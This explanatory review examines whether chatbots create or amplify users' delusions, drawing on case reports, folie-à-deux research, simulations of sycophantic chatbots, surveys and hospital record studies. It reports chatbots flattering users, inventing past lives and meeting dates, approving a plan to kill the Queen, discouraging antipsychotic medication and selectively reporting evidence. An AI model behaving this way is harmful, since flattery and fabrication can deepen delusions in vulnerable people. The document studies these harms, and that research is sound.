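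Lopez replied that most of these users take the ideas at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful and special, because the chatbot "seeded and reinforced" an inflated sense of their importance. Other commenters questioned the word "seeded", saying that in the cases they had seen, people already thought of themselves as brilliant and overlooked, and the chatbot agreed. Lopez had avoided analysing individual users, partly to protect them from hostile attention, and so had little evidence with which to answer.

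Some people must also have posted these texts out of curiosity or for fun, so we can't count every posted manifesto as a belief that a chatbot induced. This matters a great deal for a claim about delusions. It matters less for recruitment, where an AI needs people to act but may not need them to believe anything in particular.

Lopez's list of risk factors gives the amplification view some support. The strongest predictors seemed to be psychedelics or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. Lopez formed these impressions from Reddit profiles, without a comparison group of ordinary ChatGPT users, and also came across successful software developers and people who had once sneered at AI. But if the impressions are roughly right, the same persona appealed much more to some people than to others.

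### Details that the user never proposed

Micky Small is emphatic that she never asked the chatbot for role play or told it she had lived before. She first thought its claims about her past lives were "absolutely insane", but it kept making them. It told her about a soulmate she had known in 87 previous lives, with whom she had owned a feminist bookstore in 1949, and said they would meet near the beach at Carpinteria just before sunset on 27 April. Small went, dressed for a date, and nobody came. The chatbot then sent her to a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at 3:14 pm. She went there too, and stopped believing the chatbot when that meeting also failed to happen.

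Small could be misremembering how it started. Bond saw transcripts of some conversations, but the claim that nothing prompted the first message comes from Small. She was also using the chatbot to write screenplays, so it may have had plenty of fiction to build on. Even so, it's hard to believe that she supplied the bookstore, the 87 lives and the date.

But Small already believed in past lives and had long been interested in New Age ideas. Whether the chatbot amplified a belief or created one therefore depends on how broadly we describe the belief. Her general belief in past lives became more intense, which is amplification. But she also came to believe that a particular woman would be on a particular beach at sunset on 27 April, and nothing in her earlier views pointed to that. The same is true of Brooks, who had always felt capable of more and came to believe that he had broken the world's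 encryption.

Both descriptions are accurate, but only the narrow belief explains what Small and Brooks did. Small had never gone to Carpinteria because of a belief in past lives, and Brooks had never written to the National Security Agency because he felt capable of more. This is a real weakness in the amplification view, because if any vague hope counts as an earlier version of whatever the chatbot later says, every case is amplification by definition.

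### Content and conviction

The evidence is easier to assess if we separate who first put a belief's content into words from why the person accepted it. Most of the content of Ms. A's belief was her own. The chatbot supplied nearly all the detail of Small's belief, though her readiness to accept it was partly her own. Brooks supplied a loose idea about numbers, and the chatbot gave it a name, significance and uses.

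Content is the easier of the two to trace, because a full transcript shows who mentioned an idea first, and researchers can run the same conversation on several models to see which of them introduce it. The case for induction is good by these standards, since chatbots introduce specific false claims their users had not proposed.

A transcript is much weaker evidence of how strongly a user believes something. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that an encouraging reply doesn't by itself show that the user became more deluded than they would have after a different reply, especially since contradicting a delusion often fails. A defender of the amplification view could add that the illness or longing was already there, and that the talk of spirals and soulmates only shaped what the delusions were about, as radio and television did for earlier patients.

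That reply fits Ms. A better than Brooks, whose conviction rose and fell with what chatbots told him. It also fits what little we know about how often users accept this content. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even if 10,000 of them had taken up the spiral ideas, that would be about one in 19,000. Nobody has counted how many others met a persona like Solara, thought it was ridiculous and closed the window. If millions did, the few who believed it must have been unusually ready to believe it. But if GPT-4o rarely produced such a persona without a seed, we can infer very little from the low rate about how ready anyone was.

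## The view that user and chatbot build the belief together

On a third view, the user and the chatbot produce the belief together, so it's a mistake to ask which of them produced it. Micky Small, for example, already believed in past lives, and ChatGPT supplied the bookstore, the beach and the soulmate. The user says something slightly odd, the chatbot agrees and adds a detail, and the user builds on it. After a few hundred rounds, the user holds a belief that didn't exist at the start. On this view, "created" ignores what the user contributed, and "amplified" suggests that the user held the belief all along.

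In an example cited by Augustin and colleagues, a man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. The chatbot praised his "great eye" and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The man suspected that the receipt hid something, and the chatbot supplied the list of references, which were about people and fears in his own life.

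Augustin and colleagues trace such exchanges to three tendencies of chatbots: copying the user's wording, building new content from the user's ideas and history, and sycophancy. In an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, while users' language drifted more slowly towards the chatbot's. This is evidence only about wording, since people can pick up a friend's vocabulary without sharing the friend's opinions.

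### Folie à deux

The psychiatric precedent is *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share, which Lasègue and Falret named in 1877. Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, list the three conditions in the original account: a more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is plausible enough to pass on. In the standard form, the passive partner gives up the belief once the two separate. That would be a straightforward case of induction, in which an ill person passes a delusion to a healthy one.

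Later reviews of cases cast doubt on how healthy the recipients were. In *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006) examined 42 cases from 1993 to 2005. In 12 of them, the recipient had another disorder, such as schizophrenia or depression. An earlier review of cases from 1942 to 1993 found the same in 48 out of 54. Only eight of the 42 recipients were treated by separation alone, and most took medication. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the first person may only trigger an illness that a susceptible partner would have developed anyway.

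Psychiatrists have already argued about induction and amplification in cases where a human was in the chatbot's place, and they haven't settled the question there either. Many of the pairs were close relatives, who might share a genetic risk, but just over half of the later pairs were couples. Social isolation was common in both reviews, at 64% and 84% of cases. That finding could support any of the three views, since isolation is stressful and also leaves nobody to object to the belief.

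Bhutani and Huremovic describe the case that best fits the joint view. A 47-year-old woman in hospital with a stomach infection suddenly demanded protection from the FBI. Her mother, whom the psychiatrists first took for another patient, insisted that the room was bugged. The two had lived alone together for 27 years. The psychiatrists couldn't tell which woman had given the delusion to the other, because they alternately took the lead during the interview.

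Augustin and colleagues accept folie à deux only as a metaphor for what happens with chatbots, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on and isn't the dominant partner. They find the comparison useful for describing the gradual drift away from reality when neither the user nor the chatbot pushes back.

### A simulated loop

The most developed account of the loop is *Technological folie à deux* by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026. They call the loop "bidirectional belief amplification". People prefer information that supports what they already think, and a sycophantic chatbot provides it. The user's next message expresses the strengthened belief, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation that now includes it. They attribute "beliefs" to the chatbot only in the sense that it can play a character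 who has them.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation. Every conversation began with a user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was intentional. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a set level of paranoia. A second copy played the chatbot, with one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The two copies talked for ten turns, and a third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The researchers ran each of 30 pairings of user and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

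The researchers then tested whether the paranoia in one message predicted the paranoia in the other speaker's next message. They controlled for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and the speaker's own earlier paranoia. When the chatbot's message was one unit more paranoid, the user's next message was on average 0.374 units more paranoid. The effect from user to chatbot was 0.450.

Mutual influence alone isn't enough to produce a spiral. The product of the two effects is about 0.17, so if the user becomes one unit more paranoid, the chatbot's influence adds only about a sixth of a unit to the user's paranoia in return. That effect alone would soon fade. Paranoia keeps rising only if each speaker also carries over much of their own paranoia from one message to the next, as people with a real grievance often do.

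A bigger problem is that both speakers were language models. The 0.450 measures how a model responds to a paranoid user, which at least tests the right kind of system, although this model had been told to play a character. The 0.374, which matters more for delusions, measures how GPT-4o-mini responds when playing a worried employee. Language models adapt readily to the conversation, so a real employee might be much harder to persuade. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can reveal little about human thinking. Real conversations are a better test, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* finds that a model of two-way influence fits them better than one in which the chatbot has no effect on the user.

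Predisposition still matters in this loop. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk in people with mental health conditions, partly because people with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Hudon and Stip, whose stress-vulnerability account supports the amplification view, also describe chatbots as shaping psychosis through reciprocal dialogue. The two views differ mainly over how vulnerable a user must be before the conversation starts.

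### Osler's distributed delusions

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, makes the more radical claim that the delusion itself can span the person and the chatbot. She starts from a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the address of a museum in a notebook, which he consults as automatically as other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Osler treats this as a matter of degree, so the more a person uses, trusts and personalises a tool, the more their thinking is distributed across it.

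If a person's memory can extend into a tool, the tool's mistakes can become part of that memory. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot to remember his favourite places in New York. The chatbot introduces an error by adding a museum that doesn't exist, perhaps with a generated photo of him standing in it. Otto then walks around Manhattan looking for a place he "remembers".

In her main example, the belief begins with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin. Sarai replied that it was impressed. It called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise", and when he asked whether it still loved him, it answered "Absolutely I do". Doctors who assessed him after his arrest found that he had delusions and was hearing voices.

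Osler says Sarai had a dual function. Chail could use it to record and develop his plan, as he might have used a journal, but it also responded like a companion who accepted him. People constantly check their sense of reality against other people's, for example by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. A chatbot can seem to provide that check, but it usually starts from the user's own account. In Osler's example, a user tells Claude that their mother is hiding a huge inheritance from them in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her or hiring a lawyer.

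Osler also tentatively explains why Chail acted. Psychiatrists have long noticed that patients often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler wrote that none of his patients who thought they were generals had ever tried to behave like one. Agreement from something that feels like another person might make a private delusion seem shared, and so worth acting on. If this is right, a chatbot could do a lot of harm without changing what someone believes.

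One case can't show that, and some evidence suggests companionship isn't the main influence. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people answered general knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in their beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did. People may trust a chatbot on questions of fact because it seems knowledgeable, and on questions about themselves because it seems to care, but nobody has shown this for delusions.

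Osler's account doesn't really replace the distinction between creating a belief and amplifying one. A chatbot created the belief in the invented museum, whereas a chatbot amplified Chail's belief that he was an assassin. Calling a belief "distributed" also doesn't tell us how much difference the chatbot made. Suppose a delusion needed both the user's suspicion and the chatbot's agreement. It would never have formed if either had been missing, so it makes no sense to divide the effect between them, but we can still ask what would have happened to the same user without the chatbot.

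### Chandra and colleagues' model

Accounts of the loop usually rely on some human weakness, such as loneliness or a preference for being right. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the loop still works without these weaknesses. It models the user as a perfect Bayesian, who changes her mind exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

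The conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds like this one.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
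3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and it may make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The number π measures how sycophantic the chatbot is. Chandra and colleagues cite tests that put it at roughly 50% to 70% for leading models. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

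She needs very few replies to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. She assumes the chatbot is impartial, in which case it would report that vaccines are dangerous with probability 3/5 if they were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe. Each such report therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. If she starts from even odds, 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one take her to about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), or 99.2%. Eleven would leave her just short, at 98.9%.

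One false report raises the user's belief in the false opinion from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice it and have the chatbot support it again. A second false report raises her belief to 69%. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. It would have supported the true opinion in the same way if she had happened to voice that one first.

With an impartial chatbot, an unlucky run of evidence can still make the user sure of the false answer, but under the model's rules the chance is below 1%. The rate is significantly higher even when π is only 0.1. At a π of 0.6, in the middle of the range for real chatbots, the same rules imply that about a third of these users would end up sure of the false answer. When the chatbot is always sycophantic, half of the users become sure of the false answer, and the other half become equally sure of the true answer, though they have no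 better reason to be.

### Random inventions and selected truths

To test whether invented evidence misleads users even without flattery, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invents reports at random, whatever the user has said. It also misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level of π above zero. The difference can be calculated for a chatbot that never reports real evidence. Over 100 rounds, random inventions would take about 23% of undecided users past 99% confidence in the false answer, compared with 50% for flattering ones. Random inventions point each way equally often and so tend to cancel out, whereas flattering ones accumulate in whichever direction the user is already moving.

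Next they simulated a sycophantic chatbot that can report only true evidence but can choose which piece to report. It misled fewer users than the one that could invent evidence, but still significantly more than an impartial chatbot, even at a π of 0.1. With two headlines to choose from, at least one will support the false answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a headline picked at random. A sycophantic chatbot limited to true evidence can therefore give the user an accurate but misleading report in most of the rounds where she voices the false view. Companies often try to prevent false statements by making the chatbot look things up and cite its sources, but that wouldn't stop it from choosing sources that support the user's view.

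### Users who know about sycophancy

The user in these simulations handles evidence ideally but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also model a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but doesn't know how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). She estimates π and the answer to the question together. If the chatbot supports whatever she says, she infers that π is high, gives its reports little weight and stays close to 50%.

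The warning makes false certainty much rarer, though it is still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. When π is 0.6 or higher, the rate falls because the chatbot agrees so often that users can tell it isn't impartial. A chatbot that selects true facts is harder to detect, and it misleads warned users more often than one that makes things up. Its effect is significant when π is 0.2 or higher.

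Chandra and colleagues emphasise that even a small increase would affect many people if a billion used chatbots. But the increase has to be small for informed users. Someone who starts undecided and accurately understands her source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. This general limit on Bayesian reasoning holds however cleverly the chatbot selects its replies. The much larger effects in the model, up to 50%, require a user who trusts the chatbot more than is warranted.

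Real people can know about sycophancy without correcting for it so carefully. Transcripts show that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of it but carried on. In several experiments that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, while others found it acceptable or even welcome.

### Starting undecided and starting sure

People who hold the amplification view usually look for something already present in the user, such as an illness or a leaning towards the belief. The user in this model has neither, and half the time a chatbot that always flatters her will make her nearly certain of something false. Since she wasn't leaning towards the belief, this counts as induction. Yet the chatbot only supported opinions she had voiced. This is the best argument for the joint view, because it shows that agreement alone can produce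 a new conviction.

Chandra and colleagues report that a sycophantic chatbot is less likely to convince users of a false claim if they start with a stronger belief in the truth. Under the rules of their model, a user who starts at 40% belief in the false answer ends up sure of it about 26% of the time if the chatbot is always sycophantic and free to invent evidence. The figure is about 4% for a user who starts at 25%, and about 0.02% for one who starts at 10%.

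A user who starts with 1% confidence in the false belief voices it about once in 100 messages. The rest of the time she voices the true belief and the chatbot supports it. The first such reply lowers her confidence in the false belief from 1% to 0.7%. Her chance of ever becoming sure of the false belief is less than one in a trillion.

She is safe because the chatbot is not set up to argue for a particular answer. Its replies are as strong as before, but nearly all of them point towards the truth. If a chatbot argued for the false answer whatever she said, and she still trusted it to be impartial, 23 replies would raise her confidence in that answer from 1% to over 99%. So the model gives no reason to think that firm disbelief would protect people from a chatbot set up to persuade them.

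### How real conversations differ from the model

The model sets the two possible answers before the conversation starts, so it can explain how someone becomes sure of an idea but not where the idea came from. Nothing in it corresponds to ChatGPT telling Micky Small about a bookstore in 1949 or giving Brooks's theory a name. Few people would start out 50% sure that they had broken the world's encryption, either. Brooks may have come to believe it through smaller questions, each of which he was unsure about when it came up: whether his remark about numbers was interesting, whether it amounted to a theory, and whether the theory might apply to cryptography. That would fit the mechanism, but Chandra and colleagues didn't model it.

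Some of the model's omissions probably make its user safer than a real one. She doesn't get excited, lose sleep or fall in love with the chatbot, and Chandra and colleagues say they cover only how beliefs form, not symptoms such as withdrawal from friends. Other omissions put her in more danger. The chatbot is her only source of evidence for 100 rounds, whereas Brooks could check with Gemini. She also has to state a definite opinion in every round. A real person can say she is undecided, and a chatbot that agreed with her would be agreeing that the question is open.

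The model's chatbot also differs from real ones in how it handles doubt. If the user voices a doubt, a sycophantic chatbot in the model supports the doubt. ChatGPT instead reassured Brooks when he doubted himself, and it kept up its story about Small's past lives when she found it absurd. Such replies are still flattering, because most people would rather believe they are brilliant than foolish, but they contradict what the user has just said. A chatbot that replies this way pushes the user in one direction, much as a chatbot with an aim would, so real users who start out disbelieving may be less safe than the model's user at 1%.

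## Were the users already disposed to delusion?

Chandra and colleagues could specify that their simulated user had no predisposition. Real users are harder to classify, partly because "predisposition" can mean several things. A person might have a diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, a risk factor, such as drug use, lost sleep or a bereavement, or a trait, such as a tendency to see hidden meanings. They might also already hold a belief related to the delusion, as Micky Small believed in past lives before ChatGPT told her about 87 of hers.

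If chatbots are dangerous only to people with a psychotic disorder, the risk is limited to a few percent of the population, but if a few nights of lost sleep are enough, nearly everyone is at risk at some point. Whether a chatbot amplified or induced a belief depends only on what the person already believed or was leaning towards.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a patient who was predisposed to delusion by some definitions but not others. A man in his thirties came to a British emergency department convinced that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. He had no psychiatric diagnosis and no known family history of mental illness. But about a week earlier he had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a single event, then slept about five hours in six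 nights. He also had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years before.

GPT-4o told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had already taken are the more likely cause of his illness, and they call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The transcript he gave them starts after he had taken those drugs, so it can't show what he believed when he was well.

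### A survey of blog readers

In 2025 Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and got 4,156 responses. He didn't tell readers the subject in advance, so those who knew of a case were no more likely to take part. He asked whether they or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Only 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases.

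To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 people in mind, or 623,400 in all. That gives about one case per 8,000 people. Chatbots had been popular for about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Alexander checked the method by asking readers how many people close to them were identical twins or named Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% were twins and 1.2% were Michaels, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. So readers can count their acquaintances fairly well, but this doesn't show that they can recognise AI psychosis, which is less obvious than a name and easier to hide. They may also apply the term too freely. Alexander judged that six of the 66 descriptions clear enough to classify weren't psychosis, including some in which a friend treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He offers his estimated rate of AI psychosis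 only as an order of magnitude.

He sorted the other 60 cases by what the reader had said about the person's history and condition.

| History before the chatbot | Condition afterwards | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | Psychotic | 19 | 32% |
| Another major risk factor | Signs of AI psychosis | 19 | 32% |
| No risk factor mentioned | Eccentric, but mostly normal | 16 | 27% |
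| No risk factor mentioned | Clearly psychotic | 6 | 10% |

About a third of these people were predisposed to delusion if that means having a diagnosed psychotic illness, and nearly two thirds were if other risk factors count. Alexander's other risk factors are of several kinds, including psychosis-inducing drugs, post-traumatic stress disorder and an obsession with conspiracy theories. That obsession might be a trait or an earlier belief on the same subject as the delusion, depending on the conspiracy.

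Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year covers only the six people in the last row. That makes sense for a psychiatrist, but the 16 newly eccentric people matter most for judging persuasion. They had taken up crystals, become mathematical crackpots or decided that their chatbot had woken up, but were otherwise mostly normal. Because no obvious illness or drug explains the change, persuasion by the chatbot is a more likely explanation for them than for anyone else in the table. At Alexander's overall rate, about 1 in 30,000 people would become newly eccentric in this way each year, or 10,000 a year in a population of 300 million.

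The survey is weakest on this group. Alexander didn't ask about each risk factor, so "no risk factor mentioned" may only mean that the reader didn't know of one or didn't think to include it. Some of the 16 may be like his relative with the theory of evolution, in which case the chatbot amplified an old interest that their friends had never heard about.

### Two searches of hospital records

Hospital records don't depend on friends' impressions. In June 2026, the Vanderbilt team posted a preprint of its study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, which appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* four months later. The researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" in the records of about 216,000 people who had received mental health care since December 2022. They kept the patients with a psychotic disorder, and three raters read the notes.

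That left 73 patients, whom the raters divided into three groups. They judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 patients. Another 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't mention any chatbot use. A delusion about AI therefore doesn't prove that the patient ever talked to a chatbot.

In *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, Лищук (2026) reports that 61% of patients whose psychosis had been made worse by chatbots were in a first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with ordinary chatbot use and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The groups didn't differ significantly in earlier psychiatric hospitalisations, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts.

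Patients in a first psychotic episode can already have had symptoms before a chatbot influenced them, because psychosis often develops for weeks or months before anyone diagnoses it. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 were amplifier cases, whose symptoms were already there, so at least seven were in both groups. This means 39% of the patients were predisposed if that means an earlier psychotic episode, and at least 64% were if it means symptoms that came before the chatbot's influence.

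Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks chatbots are especially risky during this early phase. She told Psychiatric News (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026) that people whose psychosis is just starting are confused by what is happening and "hungry for answers". On her account, the illness begins first and the patient then turns to a chatbot, which may make it worse.

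The high rate of first episodes could have other explanations. Lee points out that doctors interview new patients at greater length and so may be more likely to record chatbot use. But longer interviews should also turn up more ordinary use, so they don't easily explain why so few patients with ordinary use were in a first episode. Age is a more plausible explanation, because the affected patients were significantly younger than the others and first episodes of psychosis usually happen to young people. The groups are also very small, with only three first episodes among the 17 ordinary users.

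The 28 affected patients were 0.013% of everyone in the records, or about 1 in 7,700. This is a share of all patients rather than of chatbot users, and it counts only cases that doctors noted. It would miss nearly all of Alexander's 16 eccentrics, since few people see a psychiatrist about an interest in something like crystals.

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, by Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues, describes a similar search in Denmark. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings suggested by ChatGPT. The words appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions, and the others had problems such as suicidal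 thoughts, eating disorders or mania. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Everyone in the Danish study was already a psychiatric patient, so it can't show what share of affected users were predisposed. It also can't show how common the problem is, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "only the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the increase over time to greater awareness among staff, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean more patients were coming to harm.

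Reports from users and their families can cover people whom hospitals miss, but the people who send them already suspect the chatbot. The reports also leave a lot out. Only 15.7% of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mention lost sleep, a factor in many of the cases that doctors have described in detail. Some of the other users may have slept well, but a report that doesn't mention sleep isn't evidence of that. Similarly, only 50 of the 102 reports with clear delusions describe the chatbot validating a belief, but it may have done so in some of the others too.

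### People at risk use chatbots more

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) studied ordinary young adults instead of patients. In July 2025, they surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in a standard screening questionnaire about 21 psychosis-like experiences and how distressing they were. Of the 952 people with usable answers, 267 (28%) scored high enough for the researchers to class them as at elevated risk of psychosis. That classification isn't a diagnosis, and most of them will probably never have a psychotic episode.

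People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but those who had tried one used it more often. Among users at elevated risk, 22% talked to a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of users at low risk. They were also about twice as likely to see the chatbot as a therapist (46% against 22%). Session length didn't differ significantly.

Predisposition is common among heavy chatbot users, so it is hard to learn much from the share of affected users who were predisposed. In the survey, 53 of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day (47%) were at elevated risk. Suppose chatbots had no effect on anyone's beliefs, and a researcher studied only heavy users who had become deluded. Nearly half of heavy users would have been predisposed from the start, and the share among the deluded ones would be higher, because predisposed people are more likely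 to become deluded for other reasons. We should therefore expect most people in such a sample to be predisposed whether chatbots amplify delusions or have no effect.

Heavy use might instead raise people's scores on the screening questionnaire, or loneliness might increase both. Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, and they say they can't distinguish these possibilities with their data.

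They also asked whether people agreed with 16 statements that describe delusion-like experiences with AI. Among users at elevated risk, 18% said they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI, compared with 4% of those at low risk. In the elevated-risk group, 28% agreed that AI can reveal "the truth that I am a special, unique, or powerful person", compared with 9% in the low-risk group. Part of the difference arises because both questionnaires ask about unusual thoughts, and someone who reports them on one will tend to report them on the other.

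The absolute numbers give less support to the view that only predisposed people are affected. There were two and a half times as many users at low risk as at higher risk, so low-risk users made up 53 of the 121 people (44%) who thought AI could reveal that they were special. Agreeing with that statement is far from having a delusion, since a person might agree after a few compliments from ChatGPT, or mean only that everybody is unique. But if chatbots give people mildly inflated ideas about themselves, a large share of those people would score as low risk on a screening test for psychosis.

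### What 0.07% of users means

OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin say this amounts to 560,000 people a week, but caution that the figure comes from an automated analysis. People often quote it as if it measured the harm ChatGPT does.

But some people would show these signs even if ChatGPT didn't exist. Roughly 1 person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any given time. If they were as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT, its 800 million weekly users would include about 3.2 million of them, nearly six times OpenAI's estimate. So an estimate of this size would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill.

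The number would also be unsurprising if ChatGPT had made 100,000 people ill. They would be mixed in with people whose illness had another cause, and the analysis misses anyone whose messages looked normal that week. We could learn something about cause from the number only if OpenAI compared it with the rate in a similar group of people who used a different version of ChatGPT or didn't use it at all.

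### Finding a vulnerability afterwards

Once someone has become deluded, it is easy to find something in their past that might explain it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 sources and summarises them in a table with a column for "baseline vulnerability". For a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students, the column includes young adulthood and being at university. For an article about adolescents, it includes an underdeveloped prefrontal cortex, which all adolescents have. One exception is a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history, who became paranoid from bromide poisoning after a chatbot's misinformation led him to replace his table salt with sodium bromide.

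*Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a man whose story matches Eugene Torres's in a similar table, and describes him as emotionally fragile after a breakup. Most adults have been through a breakup and very few come to believe they live in a simulation, so the breakup is weak evidence that he was already disposed to delusion.

The more things a researcher counts as risk factors, the less it means to find one. If there were ten unrelated risk factors, each present in 10% of healthy adults, about 65% of healthy adults would have at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That is close to the 63% of Alexander's 60 cases that had an earlier diagnosis or another risk factor.

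This objection doesn't explain the 19 people with a diagnosed psychotic illness. Only a few percent of adults have one, so a third of the sample is far more than we would expect by chance. The objection is much stronger against counting the 19 people with other risk factors, who made up 46% of the 41 people without a psychotic diagnosis. We don't know how many of the readers' other friends used drugs, had post-traumatic stress disorder or were obsessed with conspiracy theories. Alexander could have found out by also asking each reader to describe a randomly chosen friend.

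### Measuring beliefs before the chatbot

The best way to avoid these problems is to measure people's beliefs before they start using a chatbot heavily. Alexander, the two hospital teams, and Buck and Maheux all either questioned people once or looked back after something had gone wrong, and none recorded what each person had believed about the subject beforehand. Buck and Maheux call for studies that follow people over time, but none seems to have appeared yet.

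A study of this kind could ask several thousand people how likely they think it is that AI is conscious, that reality is a simulation or that they will make a great discovery. It would also record their diagnoses, sleep and scores on a screening questionnaire, then ask the same questions every few months. If chatbots only amplify existing leanings, strong new beliefs should appear almost entirely among people who already leaned towards them. If chatbots also create beliefs, some should appear among people who had thought the idea very unlikely, and more often among heavy users than among similar people who rarely use a chatbot.

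Full delusions are too rare for a study of that size. At Alexander's rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, following 5,000 people for two years would turn up about one case. The researchers would have to study smaller changes in belief, which are much more common. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 65 of the 846 chatbot users said they had discovered secret truths through AI. Even then, people who choose to use a chatbot heavily may differ from others in ways that no questionnaire picks up.

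### The April 2025 update as an experiment

Changes to the chatbot itself avoid that last problem because the company makes them for everyone at once. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because, according to MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis*, the chatbot had become "overly flattering or agreeable". Whether users received the update didn't depend on whether they were already ill, so if new delusions had become more common just afterwards, reverse causation couldn't explain it.

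The update was too brief for us to learn much from hospital data. Around 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 100 million users, that would be about 300 new cases in four days, and chance alone would often move the number up or down by 17 or so. At Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, chatbots would normally add about 11 cases in that time. Even if the update had doubled that, nobody could have distinguished the extra 11 cases from chance variation.

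The well-known cases also suggest that the update wasn't necessary. Micky Small's chatbot started telling her about her past lives in early April, before the update, and Allan Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. GPT-4o was apparently sycophantic enough without the update. Comparing that week with the weeks around it would therefore mean comparing a very sycophantic chatbot with a fairly sycophantic one.

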